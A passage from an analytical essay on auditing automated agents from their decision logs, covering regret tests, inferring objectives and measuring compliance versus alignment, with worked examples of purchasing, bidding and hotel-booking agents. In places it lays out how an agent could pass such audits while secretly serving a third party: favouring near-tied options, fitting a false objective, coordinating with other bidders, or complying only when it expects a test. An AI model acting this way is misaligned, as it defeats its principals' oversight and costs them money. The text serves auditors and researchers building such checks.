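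An advertiser's payoff is its value per click, $v$, times the clicks it gets, minus what it pays. The search engine knows the auction's rules and everyone's bids, so it can work out what a different bid would have brought. Let $\Delta P(b)$ be the change in average clicks per auction if the advertiser had bid $b$ throughout, and $\Delta C(b)$ the change in average cost. The advertiser's external regret is at most $\epsilon$ if, for every alternative bid $b$,

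$$v\,\Delta P(b)\le \Delta C(b)+\epsilon$$

Suppose an advertiser made the same bid all week. A higher bid would have brought 0.2 more clicks and cost $0.50 more per auction. If the advertiser had no regret, those extra clicks were worth no more than they would have cost, so a click was worth at most $2.50. A lower bid would have lost 0.1 clicks and saved $0.15 per auction, so a click was worth at least $1.50.

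If the auditor allows some regret, the upper limit rises to 2.5 + 5*ε* and the lower limit falls to 1.5 − 10*ε*.

| Regret allowed per auction | Lowest value per click | Highest value per click |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.50 | $2.50 |
| $0.05 | $1.00 | $2.75 |
| $0.10 | $0.50 | $3.00 |
| $0.15 | $0 | $3.25 |

The more error the auditor allows, the less they can infer from the log about the advertiser's aims. With an allowance of $0.15, the auditor can't rule out that clicks are worthless to the advertiser. Sampling error has the same effect, because an auditor who can measure regret only to within $0.10 must accept every value from $0.50 to $3.00.

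Nekipelov and colleagues define the *rationalizable set* as all pairs of value and regret that satisfy every inequality. Each alternative bid excludes the pairs on one side of a straight line, so the remaining set is convex. For any level of regret, the values that fit therefore form a single interval.

Some logs don't fit any value well. Suppose a second advertiser kept changing its bid. The comparison with a steady high bid is the same as before, but a steady low bid would have lost 0.1 clicks and saved $0.30. The low-bid comparison now implies that a click is worth at least 3 − 10*ε* dollars, while the high-bid comparison still implies that it is worth at most 2.5 + 5*ε*. Both bounds can hold only if regret is at least $0.033 per auction, and at that minimum a click must be worth about $2.67.

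The first advertiser could not have been inconsistent in this way. Nekipelov and colleagues assume that each extra click costs more than the one before. Under that assumption, any unchanging bid is the best fixed bid for some value per click. An auditor who knows nothing about the objective therefore can't tell whether an agent that always does the same thing is serving its principal badly.

### What advertisers' bids revealed

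Nekipelov and colleagues studied one week of data from nine advertisers' accounts on Bing. All nine advertisers were in the same industry and changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour, which suggests that software was doing the bidding. Each account contained many listings, individual ads with their own bids. For each listing, the researchers looked for the value per click that minimized regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

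In each account, almost 30% of listings had a value per click that left practically no regret. For the other 70%, the smallest possible regret was spread fairly evenly between zero and 40%. The method still produces a value for listings with high regret, but an auditor should trust it less because no value explains those bids well. The calculation also assumes that a click was worth the same all week.

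Only the advertisers knew what their clicks were worth, so the researchers couldn't check these values. Nisan and Noti (2018) avoided this problem in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* by assigning each player a value between 21 and 45 coins per click. They put 120 people into 24 groups of five, and each group bid for ad positions in 1,500 auctions over 25 minutes. Half the players knew their value, and the other half had to work it out from their earnings.

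Half the groups used a VCG auction, in which bidding one's true value is always the best strategy. The others used the generalized second-price auction common in search advertising, in which each advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept its position. Nisan and Noti discarded the first 750 auctions as a learning period. They calculated each player's regret at every value from 1 to 60 coins and used the value with the lowest regret as their estimate of the player's true value.

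| Auction | Method | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | Lowest regret | 23.37% |
| VCG | Average bid | 23.38% |
| Second-price | Lowest regret | 25.51% |
| Second-price | Best response to others' bids | 28.94% |
| Second-price | Equilibrium | 30.60% |

The regret method did as well as the older methods while requiring weaker assumptions about how people behave. Its advantage was statistically significant only against the equilibrium method. But its average error of about a quarter is large for an audit, and the error varied widely between players. In the VCG auctions, the typical error was about 13% for players with the highest value and about 40% for those with the lowest.

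The players with low values bid too much. Bidding sensibly would have left them in the worst ad positions, and Nisan and Noti suggest that they found this frustrating and kept trying to win. They lost more than half of what the best fixed bid would have earned them, compared with less than 6% for players with the highest value. The researchers had assigned the values at random, so the difference came from the players' situation in the auction rather than their ability.

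In the second-price auctions, the regret method overestimated the lowest value by 37% on average. A player who overbids out of frustration leaves a log similar to that of a player who values clicks more, and choosing the value with the lowest regret favours the explanation that clicks are worth more to the player. An auditor who infers an agent's objective this way may excuse the agent's mistakes by attributing them to an objective it didn't have.

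Nisan and Noti reduced the error by averaging all possible values, giving more weight to those with lower regret. This helps because it doesn't assume that people minimise regret perfectly. There is also some evidence that inferred values are useful for prediction. Hartline reports that when conditions such as supply changed, a regret-based method by Gali Noti and Vasilis Syrgkanis predicted behaviour better than standard methods did.

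### Bidders who distrusted the platform's advice

In *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets*, Jalaly, Nekipelov and Tardos (2017) used the method to study whether bidders should have followed a platform's advice. The property website Zillow had begun to auction advertising space in some areas to local real-estate agents, who did their own bidding. Zillow suggested a bid to each bidder that was designed to buy as many ad views as possible with that bidder's budget. The data came from 57 markets, and the study focused on six of the most active.

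At first, bidders used the suggestion for fewer than half of their bid changes. Those who stayed for more than five months came to use it almost every time.

Jalaly and colleagues used the bids of 72 bidders to infer what an ad view was worth to each of them. They then compared the regret from those bids with the regret from always following the advice. About 29% of bidders did better with their own bids and 21% did worse. The remaining 50% did equally well either way, but this group includes bidders who had followed the advice.

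The study concludes that bidders ignored the suggestions because they didn't trust Zillow, and that Zillow should have made its recommended bids the default. The slow rise in the use of the tool fits the explanation about trust. The support for changing the default is weaker, since more bidders outperformed the recommended bids than underperformed them, although experimenting also took them time and effort. The comparison also depends on simulated auctions, because Zillow hadn't recorded why a bidder missed an ad view. The bidders' true regret may also have been higher, since the researchers chose the value that minimized the regret of each bidder's own bids.

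Even so, the study shows how a principal could use regret to check advice from a party with its own interests. Zillow was advising bidders on advertising that it was selling. If its suggestions had consistently served Zillow at the bidders' expense, bidders who ignored them should have done clearly better, but on average they did not.

The study also found that the log gave no upper limit on how much most of the bidders valued an ad view, because they had small budgets and spent all of them. Any two bids that use up the whole budget cost the same, so the better one is whichever buys more ad views, whatever a view is worth. An auditor would have the same problem finding out how highly a purchasing agent values what it buys if the agent always spent its full quarterly budget.

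### Plausible regret

Hartline and colleagues extended the rationalizable set to swap regret and to logs that show only the options taken. Their audit uses the lowest point of the set. *Plausible regret* is the lowest swap regret obtained by trying every objective the auditor considers possible. If $\Theta$ is the set of those objectives and $R_{\text{swap}}(\theta)$ is swap regret under objective $\theta$, then

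$$R_{\text{plausible}}=\min_{\theta\in\Theta}R_{\text{swap}}(\theta)$$

If the true objective is in $\Theta$, plausible regret can't be higher than true regret.

For a seller, the unknown part of the objective is its cost per sale. The seller with the secret discount charged low-value buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, and its true cost was 0.10. The table shows the seller's regret per buyer under other assumed costs, if it could have charged any price.

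| Assumed cost | External regret | Swap regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (true cost) | −0.0007 | 0.0193 |
| 0.20 | −0.0021 | 0.0092 |
| 0.29 | 0.0009 | 0.0064 |
| 0.38 | 0.0080 | 0.0098 |

This log has no external regret if the cost is between about 0.08 and 0.27. No cost gives it zero swap regret, because 0.30 is the right price for low-value buyers only if the cost is 0.10, and 0.66 is the right price for the others only if the cost is about 0.38. As Hartline notes, low swap regret implies low external regret, so a test of swap regret never leaves a wider range of possible objectives than a test of external regret.

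If the auditor knows nothing about the cost, the seller's plausible regret is 0.0064, a third of its true regret of 0.0193. A seller that charged everyone 0.66 would have the same true regret, but its plausible regret would be zero because a cost of 0.38 would fully explain its prices. The first seller's plausible regret stays above zero because the same cost also has to explain its discount.

This argument depends on the cost staying the same. If the auditor allowed a cost of 0.10 for some sales and 0.38 for others, neither price would look like a mistake. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* describes work by Sylvain Chassang and colleagues on procurement auctions where costs can vary between rounds. These researchers test only alternatives that scale all of a firm's bids by the same factor.

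Plausible regret is easy to compute because each sale reduces profit by exactly the cost, so the gain from replacing one price with another is a linear function of the assumed cost. For each price the seller used, the auditor takes the largest gain at each assumed cost, then adds these gains together. With a finite list of prices, the total is convex and *piecewise linear*, meaning that its graph is a bowl made of straight segments. Any local minimum of this graph is also its overall minimum, so a computer can find it by moving downhill from any starting point, without trying every possible cost.

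The same method works for objectives with several unknowns if the payoff is linear in each of them. For example, an auditor might not know how much a company would pay to receive an order a day earlier or to avoid a damaged delivery. The auditor has to fix at least one weight, such as the weight on money, at a nonzero value. Otherwise every weight could be zero, which would give every option the same payoff and explain any log with zero regret. If the payoff is not linear in the unknowns, the search can be much harder. Nekipelov and colleagues warn that, in general, the rationalizable set can have any shape.

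If a log also has gaps, the missing evidence counts against the seller, while doubt about its cost still counts in its favour.

### Which objective should the agent have to meet?

An auditor can test whether regret is low for the assigned objective or for at least one acceptable objective. Suppose the advertiser with the unchanging bid was a program buying clicks for a firm, and the firm had told it that a click was worth $1. The lower bid would have saved $0.15 and lost clicks worth $0.10, so regret for the assigned objective is $0.05 per auction. If the auditor instead accepts any value from $1 to $3, plausible regret is zero, because the bid has no regret if a click is worth $2. The program passes this weaker test even though it overspent the firm's money, which benefited the company that sold the clicks.

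Regulators have good reason to use the weaker test, because they usually don't know a seller's costs. Hartline and colleagues add that courts are reluctant to rule on a seller's state of mind, as they argue. They accept that a seller can pass by acting as though its costs were higher than they are, since regulators face the same difficulty when people set the prices. This weakness can matter in practice. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, simulated sellers pass under a false cost.

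The paper's remedy is to investigate the market and narrow the range of costs. If the regulator could show that the seller with the discount had a cost of no more than 0.20, its plausible regret would rise from 0.0064 to 0.0092. For the seller that charged everyone 0.66, plausible regret would rise from zero to 0.0079.

A principal can usually set the objective itself, so it needs a range of objectives only when its instructions were vague. A firm that asked for "more customers without wasting money" didn't say what a click was worth, so it would be unfair to fail the agent for choosing a reasonable figure. The firm should choose the range before it looks at the log. Widening the range can only lower plausible regret, so someone who wanted to excuse the agent could otherwise keep adding objectives until the agent passed.

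Failing the weaker test is stronger evidence against an agent than failing the stricter one, because no acceptable objective would explain the agent's choices, though passing it is weaker evidence in the agent's favour.

Even passing the stricter test doesn't show which objective the agent is pursuing. If the firm had said that a click was worth $2, the program's regret would have been zero. But its bid would have been the same if it had valued clicks at $1.60 or $2.40, or had given some weight to another party's interests. These objectives would lead to different choices if the firm could buy extra clicks at $2.20 each. A program that valued clicks at $2.40 would buy them, and the firm would lose $0.20 on each.

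## Can a log separate the principal's preferences from the agent's own?

The uncertainty about the bidding program's aims reflects a general problem. A choice shows only that the agent ranked one option above the others it had, so every objective that ranks the chosen options first explains the log equally well.

The purchasing agent that placed the best possible orders while taking a commission from B had the same log as a loyal agent. It would place the same orders if B secretly paid it any amount below 6 points per order, because A would still be worth more to it on urgent orders. It would also place them if C paid it less than 2 points. More orders of the same two kinds can't rule out any of these arrangements.

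Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every payoff, for instance, never changes a choice. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats ambiguity as a problem only if the objectives that fit the data would lead to different results in the intended use. A company that will keep placing the same orders with the same suppliers loses nothing by not knowing about B's payments. But if a new supplier would earn the company 3 points more than B on ordinary orders, an agent that gets 5 points from B would still choose B.

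### What a change of circumstances can reveal

Computer scientists call inferring an objective from behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of objectives under which observed behaviour is optimal. The set is large and always includes the objective that gives every option the same payoff. To get a single answer, they suggested picking the objective under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. A computer can find this objective efficiently, but there is no reason to expect a disloyal agent to have it.

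Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, measured how much remains unknown when today's choice affects tomorrow's situation. They assume that the agent takes every option sometimes and better options more often, following a known formula. Let $\pi(b\mid s)$ be the probability of option $b$ in situation $s$, $\lambda$ the amount of randomness in the agent's choices, $\gamma$ the weight it gives to the future, and $P(s'\mid s,b)$ the chance that situation $s'$ comes next. Then the objective

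$$f(s,b)=\lambda\log\pi(b\mid s)+w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,b)\,w(s')$$

fits the behaviour perfectly for any function $w$ whatever. Counting shows why. With ten situations and three options in each, there are 30 unknown payoffs. The three probabilities in each situation add up to 1, so even an endless log supplies only 20 independent numbers, and ten payoffs remain free. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) puts it, this is a fact about the model, so a better estimator would not help.

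The free numbers reflect real uncertainty about the agent's motive. Suppose an agent restocks a warehouse each week by express or standard delivery. Express always leaves the warehouse full the next week, standard never does, and the agent usually picks express. It may want a full warehouse, as the company does, or it may want express bookings because the carrier pays for them. An auditor can't tell from the log which one it wants, because express bookings and full warehouses always occur together.

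If standard deliveries later become fast enough to fill the warehouse too, an agent that wants a full warehouse will stop paying for express, while one that wants the carrier's money will keep paying for it. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that observing an agent pursue the same objective in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different weights on the future, determines every payoff up to a constant. If the environments differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated probabilities cause large errors in the inferred payoffs.

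An auditor can't safely predict what an agent will do in a second environment without data from that environment. Suppose the agent uses a carrier that delivers on time 90% of the time, and the agent's choices show that using this carrier is worth 9 points to the agent on average. Any of the following objectives would fit those choices.

| Value of an on-time delivery | Value of a late one | Average if 90% are on time | Average if 50% are on time |
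|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 0 | 90 | 9 | 45 |

The agent in the last row wants late deliveries, perhaps because a competitor of the company pays for them. It behaves just like the others until the carrier becomes less reliable. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the odds of the outcomes change. For any value the choice might have under the new odds, some objective implies that value and still fits the old behaviour perfectly. The proof allows payoffs to depend on what happens after the choice, as they do here.

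They also find that an agent's mistakes can make its aims easier to infer. An agent that always takes the best option reveals only which option is best. If its mistakes instead follow a Boltzmann pattern, in which it errs more often when the options are closer in value, the frequency of its choices also shows how much better the best option is. Choosing B over C 73% of the time would mean that B is better by one unit, and 88% would mean two units. This inference depends heavily on the exact pattern, and many other kinds of error would not provide the same information.

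### Aims and errors

These results assume that the auditor knows how well the agent pursues its aims. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It treats behaviour as the product of a set of aims and a "planner", the procedure that turns aims into choices, including its biases and errors. For any aims and any behaviour, some planner would produce that behaviour from those aims.

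The agent that sent ordinary orders to C might be competent and want the commission, or it might mean well but have an out-of-date price list. It could also want to lose both the company's money and the commission but reliably do the opposite of what it intends, or it could be a program that follows a fixed rule and has no aims.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that an auditor can't find the right explanation just by choosing the simplest one. Reversing both the aims and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of a description, so the self-defeating agent is about as simple as the competent one. The fixed rule is about as simple as any explanation can be. They also argue, less formally, that the explanations people find reasonable are more complex than these. Observing the agent in more environments may not help, because a planner can be odd in a new way in each one. The auditor has to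 start with some assumptions about what a sensible mistake looks like, which can't be learned from the log.

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about inferring human preferences, but their argument applies equally to a program. It shows that behaviour alone can't prove an agent's aims. This is less of a problem for an ordinary investigation, which only has to eliminate a few realistic explanations. The company could correct the price list and see whether the orders move to B. It could also reasonably assume that honest mistakes don't depend on commissions, so if the agent favours C only in months when C pays one, an outdated price list is an unlikely explanation.

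Beliefs cause a similar difficulty, because the preferences inferred from a decision depend on what the agent believed. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, studied language models that diagnose patients and inferred how they weigh missed illnesses against false alarms. If a model puts the chance of illness at 30% and still diagnoses it, it must weigh a missed illness at least 2.3 times as heavily as a false alarm. If its actual estimate was 60%, a ratio of 0.67 would be enough. The researchers therefore asked each model for its probability separately from its decision. A shipping agent's logged forecasts can serve the same purpose, provided they are the forecasts it acts on.

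Gaps in the auditor's information can also look like preferences. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that an inferred objective can reflect constraints missing from the data. If B was out of stock on some days and nobody recorded it, the agent will appear to dislike B. *Choice via AI* (2026) models an agent that misreads the list of options, which could also lead it to make choices the principal would never have made.

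### A model with two sets of preferences

There is some evidence that language models have preferences of their own. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, offered 20 models pairs of tasks and made them start on the one they picked. The models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative, and avoided questions where the honest answer would be unwelcome to the asker. Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences. They also had to correct for several models' large biases towards options in a particular position, which an auditor could easily mistake for preferences.

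Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, offers a way to separate such preferences from the principal's. In the *Luce Alignment Model*, the agent follows the principal's preferences with probability $a$ and its own the rest of the time. In both cases it chooses by the *Luce rule*, under which an option's chance is its utility divided by the total utility of everything on offer. With $u$ for the principal's utilities and $v$ for the agent's, the chance of choosing $x$ from a set $S$ is

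$$p(x,S)=a\,\frac{u(x)}{\sum_{y\in S}u(y)}+(1-a)\,\frac{v(x)}{\sum_{y\in S}v(y)}$$

Suleymanov calls $a$ the agent's *compliance*, and the similarity between $u$ and $v$ its *alignment*.

Suppose an agent books hotels for a firm. The firm's utilities are 4 for the Garden, 2 for the Station and 1 for the Plaza. The agent's own utilities are 1, 2 and 4, in the same order, and its compliance is 0.8. Sometimes the Plaza is full, so the agent can choose only between the Garden and the Station. The table shows the expected bookings.

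| Hotels on offer | Whose preferences the agent follows | Garden | Station | Plaza | Odds of Garden over Station |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | The firm's (480 bookings) | 320 | 160 | – | 2 |
| Two | Its own (120) | 40 | 80 | – | 0.5 |
| Two | Total (600) | 360 | 240 | – | 1.5 |
| Three | The firm's (560) | 320 | 160 | 80 | 2 |
| Three | Its own (140) | 20 | 40 | 80 | 0.5 |
| Three | Total (700) | 340 | 200 | 160 | 1.7 |

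The auditor sees only the totals. The odds of the Garden over the Station are 1.5 when only those two hotels are on offer, and 1.7 when the Plaza is available too. Under a single Luce rule, the odds between two options never depend on what else is on offer, a property known as *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. The shift therefore reveals a second set of preferences. When the agent follows its own preferences, it mostly books the Plaza if it is available and favours the Station if it is not. Adding the Plaza therefore leaves fewer of these bookings at the other two hotels, and the bookings that remain there reflect the firm's preferences more strongly.

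The shift is small, so by a standard calculation an auditor would need about 4,900 bookings with each set of hotels to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If the auditor already knew that the firm would choose the Garden over the Station two-thirds of the time, about 400 bookings with two hotels on offer would be enough to detect that the agent departs from this. But the auditor still couldn't tell why, because an agent that ignored the firm completely and mildly preferred the Garden could also choose it 60% of the time.

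### When the principal's own choices are available

Suppose the firm's staff have also made many bookings themselves, so the auditor knows the principal's probabilities $h$ as well as the agent's probabilities $p$. Let $S$ be all three hotels, $T$ the Garden and the Station, $x$ the Garden and $y$ the Station. For any two sets of probabilities, define

$$\Gamma(p,h)=p(x,S)\,h(y,T)-p(y,S)\,h(x,T)$$

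This is zero when the odds in $p$ with three hotels match the odds in $h$ with two. Suleymanov proves that compliance is

$$a=\frac{\Gamma(p,p)}{\Gamma(p,h)+\Gamma(h,p)}$$

In the example, the numerator is about 0.0229 and the denominator about 0.0286, so compliance is 0.8. The auditor can then subtract the firm's part from the log. The firm would have split the 700 bookings 400, 200 and 100, and 80% of this is 320, 160 and 80. Subtracting these from the agent's 340, 200 and 160 leaves 20, 40 and 80, so the agent's own preferences are in the proportions 1, 2 and 4.

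Comparing the Station with the Plaza also gives 0.8. Comparing the Garden with the Plaza gives no estimate, because those odds are 2.125 whether or not the Station is available. In general, if the agent's choices differ from the principal's, the auditor can recover compliance and both sets of preferences, apart from the scale of the utilities. If the choices differ but the odds never shift when the available options change, compliance is zero.

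An honest agent can also produce shifting odds. If a similar hotel opened next door to the Station, it would probably draw most of its customers from the Station, and the odds of the Garden over the Station would rise for reasons unrelated to loyalty. The odds could also shift if the Plaza had rooms only in quiet months, when the firm's needs were different. Suleymanov's conditions are a partial check. The principal's own odds must stay constant, and every pair that shifts must give the same value for $a$. If either condition fails, the auditor should not use the model.

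Principals' own choices can also be a better guide than their instructions. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), one AI agent received 13 of a person's choices, and another received that person's written instructions. The agent with the choices was better overall at choosing for the person in new problems, though the results varied widely between people. The paper describes a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. An auditor who compared this booking with the traveller's usual choices could wrongly attribute the difference to the agent's own preferences, when the instructions were at fault.

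### When only the agent's choices are available

Most logs contain only the agent's choices. Suleymanov shows that if there are at least four options and the odds shift, an analyst can still recover both sets of utilities and the compliance level in all but exceptional cases, though the analyst can't tell which set belongs to the principal.

In Suleymanov's example, the principal's utilities for four options are 1, 2, 4 and 5, the agent's are 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and compliance is 75%. The analyst sets the first option's utility to 1 on both scales. For the second option, the log then gives a cubic equation whose solutions are 2, 0.8 and about 1.34. Two of these are the true utilities. To find out which, the analyst works out the compliance that each pair would imply:

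- 2 and 0.8 imply 75% or 25%, depending on which belongs to the principal.
- 2 and 1.34 imply 41% or 59%.
- 0.8 and 1.34 imply a negative probability, so they can't be right.

For the third option, one pair again implies 75% or 25%, while the others imply 6% or 94%, or an impossible value. Compliance must be the same for every option, so only 75% or 25% can be correct. This also determines which utilities belong together. The calculation uses exact probabilities, and the solutions would be less clear-cut with estimates from a real log.

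It is still uncertain which utilities are the principal's and which are the agent's. The hotel log is as consistent with a firm that prefers the Garden and has an 80% compliant agent as with one that prefers the Plaza and has a 20% compliant agent. A researcher who knows nothing about the firm can't tell which is true, but the firm can, because it knows that it prefers the Garden.

Logs without shifts are a more serious problem because they may come from an agent that always follows the principal, one that never does, or one that shares the principal's preferences. An agent that works entirely for someone else therefore leaves a log as consistent as a loyal agent's, and the auditor can tell the two apart only by finding out what the principal wanted.

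### Compliance without alignment

Even if an auditor knows the principal's preferences completely, one question remains open. The table shows how four agents would divide 700 bookings among the three hotels.

| Agent | Compliance | Own utilities | Garden | Station | Plaza |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient, with opposed preferences | 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| Independent, with the firm's preferences | 0 | 4, 2, 1 | 400 | 200 | 100 |
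| Half obedient, with the firm's preferences | 0.5 | 4, 2, 1 | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| Independent, with opposed preferences | 0 | 1, 2, 4 | 100 | 200 | 400 |

The first three agents produce the same log. When compliance is 1, the agent's own utilities have no effect on its choices. When its utilities match the principal's, it makes the same choices at any level of compliance. No amount of data on these choices can distinguish a perfectly obedient agent with bad aims from an agent that shares the principal's aims.

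The distinction matters when the firm's preferences change or the agent stops deferring to them. If the firm moves its offices and comes to prefer the Station, the obedient agent will switch, while the independent agent that happened to share the firm's old preferences will keep booking the Garden. If the obedient agent stops deferring to the firm, it will start booking the Plaza.

A principal can test for compliance by changing its instructions. Yamin and colleagues told models how to weigh missed illnesses against false alarms, then estimated the weights each model used from its decisions. All the models struggled to adopt the weights they were given. They also struggled to describe the weights that explained their own decisions, so asking a model about its objectives is a poor substitute for observing its choices. These failures may reflect limited ability as much as competing preferences.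 A deceptive agent might comply only when it expects a test, so Suleymanov suggests comparing compliance in the laboratory and in real use.

### How this compares with a regret test

The Luce Alignment Model requires varying sets of options and assumes that the principal's and the agent's preferences both produce choices by the Luce rule. A regret test requires neither, but it measures only what the principal lost, whereas the model describes what the agent wants and how often the agent defers to the principal.

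The two methods can disagree about the same agent. Suppose a night at the Garden is worth 4 points to the firm, a night at the Station 2 and a night at the Plaza 1. When all three are available, the fully compliant agent copies the firm's habits and earns an average of 3 points, so its swap regret is 1 per booking. The 80% compliant agent has a swap regret of about 1.26. Most of that regret comes from copying the firm's inconsistency, and only 0.26 comes from the agent's own preferences.

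The regret test works well for an agent that reliably makes the best choice. An agent that always booked the Garden, for example, would have no regret. But the model can't describe such an agent, because the Luce rule gives every option some chance of being chosen. The agent's log also contains no odds to compare, so fitting the model tells us almost nothing about the agent's motives.

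## How could an agent pass the test and still serve another end?

A pass limits how much the principal can have lost. Suppose an auditor sets the target $r$ at 0.05 for payoffs between 0 and 1, so an agent passes if its estimated regret plus the margin for error is at most 0.1. An agent whose true regret was 0.1 or more would have at most a 5% chance of passing. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that no replacement rule would have raised the measured payoff by as much as 0.1 per decision.

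The loss can be large even within this limit. If the full payoff scale is worth $50 per decision and the agent makes 100,000 decisions a year, it can cost its principal almost $500,000 a year and still pass. Passing also doesn't show why the agent chose as it did. The limit covers only the payoffs that the auditor measures, the gains that replacement rules can capture, and the average over one run of decisions, so an agent can serve someone else in ways that the limit doesn't cover.

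### A false objective that fits the log

An auditor who doesn't know the assigned objective has to pass any agent whose plausible regret is low. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* shows by simulation that a seller can pass this way without anyone planning it. The million-round simulation has two sellers, with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each sets its prices by Q-learning, a common trial-and-error learning method. The program keeps a score for each price and, except when it experiments, charges the price with the highest score. It updates a score by moving it 5% of the way towards the sum of the latest profit and 99% of the highest current score.

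This kind of program treats the market as fixed even though its rival is also learning, so its scores are inaccurate. According to the paper, this inaccuracy causes the high prices that follow. The table compares the prices the sellers settled on in most runs with the most profitable equilibrium.

| | Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
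| Most profitable equilibrium | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.159 | 0.114 |
| Q-learning | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.169 | 0.122 |

In this simulation, seller 1's estimated regret is 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1 and 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With the example threshold of 0.006, seller 1 therefore fails if the regulator knows its cost and passes if the regulator considers 0.3 possible.

A longer log wouldn't solve this problem. The researchers calculated regret from the true demand, with no sampling error, and found the same pattern, with the lowest regret at a cost of about 0.25. When seller 2 charges 0.65, a price of 0.60 is seller 1's best choice for any cost between about 0.21 and 0.31, so the collusive log is almost the same as the log of an honest seller with higher costs.

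One remedy is to record the objective before the agent starts work. The paper suggests that regulators could require third-party pricing programs to log the costs that sellers enter. In the simulation, both sellers entered their true costs, so this record would have exposed seller 1. It would not expose a seller that entered a false cost of 0.3 to get higher prices. The paper treats that as a different problem, because the seller, not the algorithm, is then responsible for the high prices.

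A principal should write its own objective for the same reason. If the agent's vendor writes it, the vendor could heavily weight a feature that only supplier C offers, which would make C look like the right choice. Even with an honest record, the test covers only what the payoff measures. For instance, an agent could tell a supplier about the company's future orders and still show no regret on past orders if the auditor scores them on price and delivery.

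### Favours between near-equal options

The corrupt purchasing agent failed the test because C was 2 points worse than B on ordinary orders. Suppose C improves its offer from 6 points to 7.9, just below B's 8. The agent still sends C all 50 ordinary orders and collects its commission, but the company now loses only 5 points in total. Swap regret falls from 1 to 0.05 per order on a scale that runs to 10, which would pass under most practical thresholds. Any commission above 0.1 points would make the agent prefer C.

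C can choose its offer with the threshold in mind, and when the log is short, C doesn't have to come very close to B. The firm that had logged ten thousand flight bookings could set its target no lower than about 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, so fairly large differences between airlines would count as near-ties.

The agent can also limit its favours to a small share of decisions. Lin and Chen point out that an agent with an average regret of $\delta$ could make choices that are $\sqrt{\delta}$ worse than the best option in a fraction $\sqrt{\delta}$ of its decisions. With an average regret of 0.01, for example, its choices could be 0.1 worse in one decision out of ten.

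Collina, Roth and Shao (2023), in *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents*, study choices that are nearly tied for an agent with low swap regret for its own payoff. For example, a hedge fund might invest a university's endowment for a fee, and two investments can be almost equally good for the fund but very different for the university. Economists traditionally assume that an agent breaks exact ties in the principal's favour, but Collina and colleagues argue that it is much less reasonable to expect the agent to give up small gains for the principal.

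Their solution is a "stable" contract, under which every alternative to the agent's best choice is either clearly worse for the agent or almost as good for the principal. They show how to find good stable contracts when the agent receives a fixed share of the revenue, and give an example of a game that has none.

A contract like this offers little protection against a secret commission. If the purchasing agent's operator received 10% of the company's payoff, it would earn 0.80 points from an ordinary order sent to B and 0.79 from one sent to C. A commission of just over 0.01 points would be enough to change its choice.

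An auditor can instead check whether choices between near-equal options follow a third party's interest. The auditor collects the orders for which B and C looked about equally good, and compares C's share of them in months when C paid a commission with its share in months when it didn't. If C normally gets half of these orders, the auditor needs about 390 of them from each kind of month to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level. A full regret test needs far more orders, because the auditor has to estimate the payoffs of options the agent rejected rather than just count choices.

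The auditor has to know who pays commissions and when, which a corrupt agent will try to hide. An honest agent may also start to favour supplier C for a harmless reason at the same time as the commissions begin. For example, if C moves to the top of the supplier list in the month it starts paying commissions, a language model with a bias towards the first option will send it more orders.

The principal could also choose at random among offers that are within, say, 0.2 points of each other. The company would lose 0.05 points per ordinary order on average, half as much as it loses with the corrupt agent, and C couldn't get chosen more often by paying the agent. The principal needs its own estimates, because an agent that supplies them can decide which offers count as close.

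Several agents can exploit the same tolerance together. Xu and colleagues describe bidders who coordinate while each keeps its overall distribution of bids unchanged. A regret test lenient enough to pass ordinary noisy bidders passes these bidders too, because coordination doesn't raise their regret above the usual level. Xu and colleagues estimate from real bidding data that a coalition of five would take between 4.6% and 10.6% of the seller's revenue, depending on how the ordinary noise is measured. Each bidder's log looks normal on its own, so an auditor would have to compare the logs.

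### Knowledge the agent doesn't use

The lazy purchasing agent that sent every order to B had no swap regret, although the company earned only 600 points of a possible 900. A corrupt agent may have reason to do the same. If B pays the agent a commission, its orders don't change until the commission exceeds 6 points per order, when it starts sending every order to B. The company then loses 300 points, but the agent's swap regret is still zero.

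An auditor who can see which orders were urgent can catch this by testing replacement rules that depend on the kind of order as well as the supplier. An example is "whenever an order was urgent and you chose B, choose A instead". If $x_t$ is the context of decision $t$, here the kind of order, *contextual swap regret* is

$$R_{\text{context}}=\max_{\sigma}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u_t(\sigma(a_t,x_t))-u_t(a_t)\bigr]$$

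The table compares the two measures for agents that take commissions.

| Commission per order | Urgent / ordinary orders go to | Company earns | Swap regret | Contextual swap regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B pays less than 6 | A / B | 900 | 0 | 0 |
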